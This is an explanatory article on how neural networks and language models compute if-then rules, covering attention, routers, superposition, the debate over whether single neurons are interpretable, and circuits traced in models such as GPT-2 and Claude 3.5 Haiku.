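The bias set the threshold in the one-neuron dog/cat network, but many current models, including Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, have no biases in their MLP layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do have them. Without a bias, a neuron's weighted sum is 0 whenever its inputs are all 0. If its only input is x, its gate can switch only at x = 0.

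The simplest substitute for a bias is an input that never changes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) treats a bias as equivalent to a constant entry in the activation vector. If one entry is always 1, a weight of −5 on that entry turns x into x − 5. Many models could get such a constant from the marker that opens every text. The marker's position can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt, and an attention head can copy it to any later position.

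Models also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, typically by dividing every entry by a measure of their overall size. This changes the size of x − 5 but not its sign, so the threshold stays at 5.

Some comparisons need no constant. If the prompt supplies both the number x and the threshold t, and attention has brought them to the same position as simple magnitudes, then weights of 1 and −1 give x − t. The same two weights work for "greater than 3" and "greater than 5". A bias could not supply t, because it is the same for every prompt.

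### Attention as selection by matching

An attention head chooses among positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every available position, and the score for a position is the (scaled) dot product of the two. The softmax function turns scores into weights:

Aⱼ = e^(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ e^(scoreₖ)

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. With two candidates, a lead of 4 gives the winner about 98% of the weight, and a lead of 8 gives it 99.97%. The winner's share shrinks as candidates are added. Against 100 rivals that are each 4 behind, it gets only 35%, and it would need a lead of about 8.6 to reach 98% again. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one candidate in a short prompt may therefore spread its weight across many as the prompt gets longer.

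If the two candidate positions hold the vectors b and c, and the first position's attention score is 4 higher, the result is 0.98b + 0.02c. This is the formula s·b + (1 − s)·c again, with the attention weight as s. The result always lies between the two values. Because the head copies whatever is at the winning position, it would work with any word the prompt put there. One head could route the answer for the dog/cat rule if its query matched the first answer word when the test succeeded and the second when it failed.

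A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the head always selects something. It can switch off only by putting its weight on a position whose vector has little effect.

### Routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, which is again a weighted sum of the residual stream. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

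Softmax gives every candidate some weight, however small, but the router gives none to an expert that falls just below the cut-off. A tiny change in the input can therefore swap one expert for another and make the layer's output jump. This lets such models represent discontinuous functions, which ReLU networks cannot do. The car park with flat charges needs only two experts, one that always outputs 10 and one that always outputs 20, and a router that chooses between them by comparing x − 5 with 0.

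The router is the closest of the three gates to a program's if-statement, because it skips the branch it does not choose. But nobody writes its conditions by hand either. They are directions in the residual stream learned during training, and they need not correspond to any concept people have a name for.

### Many ANDs on few neurons

So far, each rule has had its own neurons. But rules may share neurons, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition).

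Suppose a layer receives 1,000 yes-or-no features, and a later layer might depend on whether both features in any given pair are on. With one ReLU(a + b − 1) neuron for each pair, the layer needs 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues found a way to use far fewer, but their method introduces small errors. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it stays off unless at least two features in its subset are on. The next layer estimates whether a and b are both on by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

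If there are 10,000 neurons and each feature has a one-in-ten chance of being in each subset, about 100 subsets will contain both a and b.

- If a and b are on and nothing else is, all 100 neurons output 1, and so does the average.
- If a and c are on, only the neurons that read c as well output 1. There are about 10 of them, so the average is about 0.1.
- If c and e are on, only about one neuron in the 100 reads both, and the average is about 0.01.

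A cut-off at 0.5 gives the right answer in all these cases, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500. But this works only when few features are on at once. If a is on, b is off and nine other features are on, the average rises to about 0.9, which is above the cut-off and gives a false yes.

For m features, with a fixed limit on how many can be on, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. That assumes each feature arrives on its own input. In the more realistic case, the features arrive in superposition too, and one layer needs Õ(√m/ε²) neurons, where ε is the largest error allowed and the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. (Their abstract gives a looser bound of m^(2/3). They need that growth rate for deep stacks of such layers, with extra layers in between to correct errors before they build up.)

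The logarithmic factors are large. In the proof for separate inputs, the number of neurons grows as log⁸ m/ε². When m is 1,000, log⁸ m is about 5 million (using natural logarithms), ten times the number of pairs. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only when m is very large. The 10,000-neuron example needs fewer neurons because its figures are averages, with no guarantee for every pair.

The result also assumes that features are strictly on or off and that only a few are on at a time. The paper leaves open whether most features in real models are sparse in this way, and allows that its whole picture "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proved the first lower bounds on what such computation requires. Training may also find a different solution. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small network trained on the same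 task developed dense circuits, in which neurons contribute to many outputs, instead of the sparse random subsets used in the proof.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases already contains the AND of every pair of input features, in the sense that a suitable weighted sum of the layer's activations recovers it. Since this requires no training, recovering "a and b" from a model's activations does not show that any later layer uses it.

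### Are single neurons readable?

In the construction above, no neuron has a meaning of its own. Each responds to any two members of a random collection, and only averages over many neurons are informative. Researchers had long reported neurons in real networks that looked like this. The best-known, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and superposition was the leading explanation for them. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

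In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata had helped to find the examples used to argue for superposition, and the new essay reinterprets them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats and cars.

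A neuron has two poles, one for each sign its activation can take. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

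The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could classify all of this as one job or as three, depending on whether they wanted the neuron to look tidy.

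The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of this judgement with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a harder test because a merely plausible description wouldn't help with it.

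The 92.2% figure invites the reading that a model needs only a handful of neurons at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked this on 23 open models by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model then had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons rose:

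| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The direction is the same in every family, but the families with the largest increases also span the widest range of sizes, so the differences between families may not mean much. In larger models, a smaller fraction of the neurons is active, but an explanation of what the model does on a single token would have to mention more neurons.

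Goodfire's figure is low partly because it leaves out the shared expert. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and did not change the shared expert. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%, still well below the figures for the dense models.

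The router may also make expert neurons look more selective, because they receive only the tokens it sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that some of the "if" in an expert neuron's behaviour belongs to the router, though the result may not hold for the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

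### What fires a neuron and what it adds

The argument so far was about what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied how a neuron's firing affects the model's output. A neuron can only add a multiple of its one output vector, so they asked what that vector contributes.

Shone and Dunlap open with a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and it adds "John" in both cases. Judged only by when it fires, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it fires did not mention John. The neuron adds "John" when its gate is open and its up value is negative, so the direction that means "John" is −w. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated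 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push that the context turns on or off. This is close to an if-then rule, with the gate and up values as the condition and the output vector as the consequence. The "John" neuron has an OR in its condition and a single consequence, much as a program might run the same line for several cases. Counting the kinds of text that activate such a neuron would make it look messier than it is.

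Not every neuron is this tidy. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes one in Gemma 3 270M that responds to web styling and to conversational prose, and another that responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model so that only a few neurons can be active at once. Automatic descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866, which is 43% higher than the score of about 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would score 0.5. There would have been less to gain if neurons were already tidy in every model. Both results may have more to do with model size than with neurons in general, since Gemma 3 270M is the smallest of its family and Cammarata expects neurons in small networks to cover broader concepts.

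### Readable parts and an unread whole

The sceptics mostly object to the conclusion that people drew from this work. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also criticises the work for stretching the word "readable". Cammarata concedes that some readers have gone too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

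Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, as the network that sorts 16,384 numbers shows. Each of its neurons is fully understandable, because it outputs how much one number exceeds another, or 0 if it doesn't. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know that the network sorts, because the method depends on how the comparisons are arranged. Labeling each part is a real advance if the parts were previously unintelligible, but most of the explanation is still missing.

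Some work studies groups of neurons rather than single ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly on neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups that recur across prompts. In one case, six neurons and four "always on" neurons were enough to largely preserve a model's prediction after the experimenters removed all other MLP computation in the same six layers. That is far fewer than 286,000, but the other layers were intact, and preserving one prediction requires much less than preserving everything a model does with a token. Many prompts had no such explanation.

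### A neuron for "greater than 5"

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose description is "fires on numbers greater than 5", and the description predicts its behaviour well. This would be good evidence that the model computes something close to the test in the dog/cat rule, but it would not settle where the threshold is. Tigges and colleagues find that their descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. In a neuron like ReLU(x − 5), the strong activations come from numbers like 95 and 100, which would also fire the neuron strongly if the threshold were 7. Only 6 and 7 distinguish the two thresholds, and they produce the weakest nonzero activations. Ignoring weak activations may do little harm when the neuron represents a concept such as the Titanic, but they are needed to locate a threshold.

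The description would also leave out how the model routes the neuron's output to an answer. If the neuron's output vector adds "dog", the neuron could carry a stored rule, but it would promote the wrong word if a prompt swapped the two. To follow a rule given in the prompt, the model needs a later component that reads the neuron's output and selects whichever word the prompt assigns to that outcome. Researchers would have to trace connections to find that component, and ablate or patch the neuron to show that the answer depends on it. Even then, a second neuron might do the same job when the first is removed.

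Most published descriptions come from ordinary text, which seldom contains newly invented rules. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. For example, anyone who reads the dog/cat rule can predict "dog" for 8, so a neuron's description adds something only if it predicts a less obvious result, such as a mistake at 5 or a failure with negative numbers.

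The model may still have the rule even if the researcher finds no such neuron. The random-subset network computes "a and b" reliably as long as few features are on, even though each of its neurons looks jumbled when examined alone.

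## Which learned if-then rules have been traced in trained models?

Hänni and colleagues designed their random-subset network by hand. Training can produce a similar arrangement, and when the network is small enough, people can read the rule from its weights. In language models, researchers have traced a few stored rules, mostly by intervening while the model runs.

### Logic formulas in a small network

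In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The target was a randomly chosen formula that gives yes if both inputs in any of eight pairs are on. The pairs, which include 3 and 11, 9 and 13, and 2 and 6, use every input once. They trained the network only on 30,000 examples with their answers, without giving it the formula.

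Training spread each pair over several neurons, although eight AND neurons, one per pair, would have been enough. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and each of those neurons has a negative bias that tends to keep it off unless two of its inputs are on. Neuron 4 also serves three other pairs, so you can't tell from its firing which pair is on. In an article for Red Hat, the three researchers count six of these neurons active when inputs 3 and 11 are on, but only two when 3 and 4, which are not a pair, are on.

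Two active neurons would still produce a wrong answer by themselves, because the output neuron has no bias and gives yes whenever its total is positive. Other neurons with negative output weights prevent this. Neuron 3 has positive weights on inputs 3 and 4, so it fires strongly for that false pair and lowers the total. Its weights on inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it lowers the total only slightly for the true pair. Each bias sets the threshold for its own neuron, not for the whole rule, and the answer is yes when the positive contributions to the total exceed the negative ones.

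Adler and colleagues knew the formula, so they could check their results against it. They matched each input with the one whose first-layer weights were most similar, ignoring signs. When a network had enough training data to do well on new examples, this almost always recovered every pair. There are about two million ways to pair up 16 inputs, so luck cannot explain the result, even though no one ran the network or intervened in it. The method assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and it recovers only which inputs belong together.

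The pattern is less clear for harder formulas. When each condition required four inputs, more of the neurons that favour yes had positive biases as the number of conditions grew. Training errors appeared once there were about as many conditions as hidden neurons.

Reading weights directly is also riskier in a language model. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that helpful and harmful connections in a trained transformer have weights of every size. Someone who looked only at the largest weights could miss an important circuit and find connections that never matter on real text.

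### Greater-than in GPT-2

One early rule traced in a language model was a comparison between years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, usually continues with two digits above 32. On average, the probability it gives to all later years combined is 81.7 percentage points higher than the probability it gives to all other years combined.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching to identify the components responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. Seven attention heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP layers then raise the scores of later years. When this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received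 "01", the gap was still 72.7 points. When the inputs were swapped, the gap was −36.6 points.

Each neuron in this circuit can only scale one fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the scores of the output years. The correct pattern changes with the start year, so no neuron has a threshold at 32. Hanna and colleagues added up the effects of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer and found that together they roughly computed greater-than. Including more neurons made the cut-off sharper.

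GPT-2 also uses this circuit where a later year is wrong. When a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model must fill in the year it started, it uses the same components and again predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where a number above 32 would be correct, it uses other components and repeats 32. So the circuit is not triggered by the need for a larger number, although its output on the original sentences suggests that it is.

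Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later examined the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a model's MLP neurons with a much larger set of learned features. Some features promoted large years regardless of the start year, and one contributed only for start years from 6 to 14. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt about the year 1711, so similar narrow features may cover other ranges.

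### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In Python code, quoted text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same applies to double marks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced this rule almost completely in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by changing how they trained the model. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so there are few connections to trace for each neuron.

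They then pruned the model. A second training procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons, or single channels that a layer reads or writes) that could still do the task when every other node stayed frozen at its average value. For closing a string, 12 nodes and 9 connections remained. They work as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals. The detector signal is positive for either kind of mark. The type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
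2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always the same positive number, so the head puts its weight on the opening mark and skips the text in between.
3. The head copies the type signal to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

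The first layer therefore carries out the test, and the head passes on the result as the sign of a number. The head doesn't need to copy the number exactly, because the threshold is at zero. Suppose the type signal is −1 at a single opening mark and 0 everywhere else, and the head gives the opening mark 98% of its weight. The head then outputs −0.98, which leads to the same choice between the two marks as −1 would.

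The model still performs the task almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit is frozen at its average. Ablating the circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damages performance. Gao and colleagues also used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes, and they say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on their test prompts.

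Those prompts differ only in the opening mark, but ordinary code often contains several strings, and the circuit as described has no obvious way to select among them. The detector signal is positive for both kinds of mark and the query never changes, so an earlier opening mark of the other kind should also draw some of the head's attention, and the two type signals should partly cancel. Something outside the circuit would then have to determine which closing mark is correct.

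The circuit accounts for 9 of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network, and this task does not use the others. Some nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text, but others do not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines the quote-detecting neurons one input weight at a time and attaches labels such as "inside double-quoted span" to the contexts where each weight matters.

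*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the full models compute. Freezing most of a network reveals a small part that can perform the task, but the intact network may perform it differently.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another circuit from the same work has a sharp threshold but compares the wrong quantity. The task is to close a Python list with one square bracket if it is a simple list, or with two if it is a list inside a list. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Its output is roughly

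opening brackets ÷ tokens so far

A later head turns this average into a yes or no. It has a learned sink, which acts like an extra position with a fixed score and nothing to copy. A real token gets almost none of the attention weight when its score is well below the sink's, and almost all of it when its score is well above. In the circuit, a higher bracket average raises the scores of the real tokens, so the head copies a signal for the double closing bracket on nested lists but outputs almost nothing on simple lists, where the sink takes nearly all the weight.

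Suppose the switch happens at an average of 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model closes both lists correctly. After twenty tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.1, and the model should wrongly treat the nested list as simple. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, then produced it in the full, unpruned model by making the lists longer. They also got the model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

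These tests are stronger evidence than the pruning alone because they use new inputs and don't alter the network. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the averaging may not be specific to sparse models. The description is less complete than the one for quotation marks because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. The researchers say they are only "reasonably confident" in it.

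### What sparsity costs

When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over 20 simple Python tasks. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work.

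For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. Gao and colleagues had not managed to sustain this improvement beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and had chosen them because they looked simple.

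Sparse models can also help explain dense ones. In preliminary experiments, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

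### Breaking a line before a word that will not fit

Old emails, court rulings and many source files limit the width of their lines, with a break wherever the next word would run past the margin. A language model receives text as tokens, so its input shows neither the margin nor the individual characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, still places these breaks well by the third line of a text.

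Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how it does this. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model breaks the line. The rule is

if next word length > line width − characters so far, break the line

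None of these three quantities appears in the input, so the model has to compute all of them.

The model estimates the number of characters since the last line break using attention heads in its first two layers. The vector for each token already reflects how many characters the token has. Each counting head attends to the previous line break if it is close, and otherwise spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of about four characters per token, with a correction when the tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads are informative over different ranges, and their sum is much more accurate than any one of them. The estimates from five heads in the first layer have an R² of 0.93 with the true count (1 would be perfect), and those from eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

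Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that lay mostly within six dimensions. This is more complex than storing the count as one number that grows with every character, though they could also read the count off the residual stream as a single number with high accuracy.

Attention explains why a curve is useful. If the count and the line width were plain magnitudes, a head's query-key score for 42 and 50 would be 42 × 50, and it would keep growing with either number. Nothing special would happen as the text approached the margin. Now put the numbers around a circle instead, with count i at angle iα and width k at angle kα. Their dot product is

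cos((k − i)α)

which is largest when the two are equal. Rotating one set of points by the angle for eight characters moves the peak to the place where eight characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width, so the model does not need a separate threshold for 50, 60 and 70.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads. A plain circle would not separate the character counts sharply enough. With one degree per character and peak similarity at eight characters remaining, a line with 30 remaining would still score cos(22°) = 0.93. The extra dimensions let the curve twist, which makes similarity fall off faster. The model also uses several boundary heads that peak at different distances. One of them gives about the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17, and the others tell these cases apart.

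Near its end, the network compares the number of characters remaining, r, with the length of the next word, ℓ. The curved representations have already been used to compute r from count and width. Because r and ℓ vary along almost perpendicular sets of directions, every pair (r, ℓ) has its own place, and a flat boundary at ℓ = r separates the words that fit from those that don't. With r = 8, for example, a word of length 6 fits and one of length 10 doesn't. The comparison therefore only requires computing a weighted sum, ℓ − r, and checking its sign.

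Several interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that holds the count greatly increased the model's errors where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, as did altering the number of characters remaining.

The flat boundary separates real cases in text with an AUC of 0.91. Given one position that is followed by a line break and one that is not, it ranks the two correctly 91% of the time. This figure measures how well a simplified, three-dimensional version of the rule predicts line breaks, not how much of the model's behaviour the account explains. Some of the errors come from the model's guesses about the next word.

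The account also led to a way to make the model err by changing only its input text. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to source code, they attend instead to the marker "@@", where a new count might reasonably start. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mainly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt it more.

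It is unclear how the model combines the slightly different lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. The model must also need something beyond the flat boundary to handle words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that model size alone does not determine how well open models place line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with patching and with probes (simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from activations), because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the curves only after using a large dictionary of learned features to see which quantities the model kept separate.

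### Declining to answer unless the name is familiar

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When it is asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can find no record of such a person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's rule is closer to "decline, unless the name is known" than to "if the name is unknown, decline".

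The researchers traced it with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of which features raise or lower which others. The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers tested their main conclusions by intervening in the model itself.

A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. It receives more from "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Features for known people and known answers push both groups down. In rough form, the "can't answer" signal is

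ReLU(default + unfamiliar name − known name)

This resembles the inhibitory input of a McCulloch-Pitts unit, except that the suppression varies in strength, so a weakly recognised name can lower the signal without switching it off.

When the researchers turned up the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism, and they give no figure for how much of the behaviour it covers.

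One of the model's mistakes suggests that the condition for answering is closer to "this name is familiar" than to "I know the answer". Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without knowing a paper he wrote.

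The researchers estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method may also misrepresent the order of the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small network with a known mechanism, transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output.

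Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another learned condition in the same model. The model's accuracy on 129 two-option questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when each question came with a stated harmful purpose, because the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option no longer attended to it reliably.

### Sharp thresholds and partial contributions

| Rule | How the model computes the condition | What sets the threshold | A known failure |
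|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a logic formula | Several shared neurons per pair | Biases, and the balance of neurons for and against | Formulas with too many conditions |
| Later year | Seven heads and four MLP layers | The start year | Questions about when something started |
| Matching quotation mark | Two neurons and one head | The sign of one signal | None reported on the test prompts |
| Nested list | An average over all tokens | A learned sink | Very long lists |
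| Line break | Many heads, each with a partial estimate | The space left on the line | "@@" in ordinary prose |
| Declining to answer | Groups of features that raise or suppress one another | The balance between them | Familiar names with unknown facts |

The quotation-mark circuit is the most concentrated, but that may reflect the training method more than the rule. Adler and colleagues' network had enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron, yet ordinary training still mixed them. Gao and colleagues discouraged such mixing by allowing very few connections. Their circuit is good evidence that two neurons and an attention head can match quotation marks in a transformer, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary language model does it with so few parts.

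A model's behavior can also look like a sharp rule when none of the parts producing it is sharp. In GPT-2, ten neurons together compute only an approximate greater-than comparison, and the cut-off becomes clearer as more neurons are added. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, each counting head is imprecise, but the sum of their outputs is accurate enough to place line breaks.

The bracket counter has the opposite problem. Its last step is close to a clean switch that responds to the density of opening brackets. Density goes along with nesting only while lists are short, so someone who tested only short lists could wrongly describe the rule as "if the list is nested, use two brackets". To identify the rule, the researchers had to find both the threshold and what the network was comparing with it.

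## How does a language model carry out an if-then rule given in its prompt?

Training fixed the rules in the last section, but a rule given in a prompt can change from one prompt to the next. When the rule's two answer words can be swapped, a single threshold is not enough to carry it out. Thavarasa and Sukumar asked whether the model does this in two separate parts, a test that checks whether the number is greater than 5 and routing that turns the result into an answer word.

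### Four prompts that separate truth from answer

Each of Thavarasa and Sukumar's prompts contains the rule, eight worked examples (such as 0 with "cat" and 6 with "dog") and a final number, for which the model supplies the word. Changing only the number from 8 to 3 both makes the condition false and changes the answer to "cat", so they also swapped the words in the rule.

Take a base prompt with the standard rule and the number 8, whose answer is "dog". The experimenters replace its residual stream at the last position, after one layer, with the one from another prompt. The later layers then finish the job, and they can still read the standard rule at the earlier positions. What comes out depends on what the copied vector carried:

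| Copied from | Its own answer | Result if the vector carries the truth value | Result if it carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, both prompts have the answer "dog". If copying the vector from one to the other gives "cat", the vector must have carried something other than a finished answer, such as the fact that the condition is false, which the base run then combined with its own mapping.

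Thavarasa and Sukumar set their criteria before running the experiments. A model had to get at least 85% of the base prompts right, and they discarded any item where it got any of the four prompts wrong. A changed answer counted only if the two words together kept at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that break the model. They then picked the layer where changing only the number had the most effect. At that layer, the prompt in the last row had to change the answer at least 60% of the time, and the prompt with only the words swapped could change it at most 20% of the time.

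### From condition to answer word

They tested Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rule and the layout but left the digits and the answer words unchanged. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met the criteria.

The switch from following the condition to following the answer word is sharpest in Gemma-3-4B. With the English rule, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. Patches from the prompt with only the answer words swapped never changed the answer, while patches from the prompt with both the condition and the answer words changed did so 97–100% of the time. At layer 23, patches from the first prompt changed the answer 99% of the time and patches from the second never did, so from there on the patches followed the answer word.

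| Model | Layers in total | Condition clearest at | Answer word takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27 | 29–35, depending on language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 30 |

In the two larger models, the prompt with both changes gradually loses its effect over the layers in between, while the prompt with only the number changed still works. The vector in those layers seems to hold some of both signals, which agree only when the mappings match.

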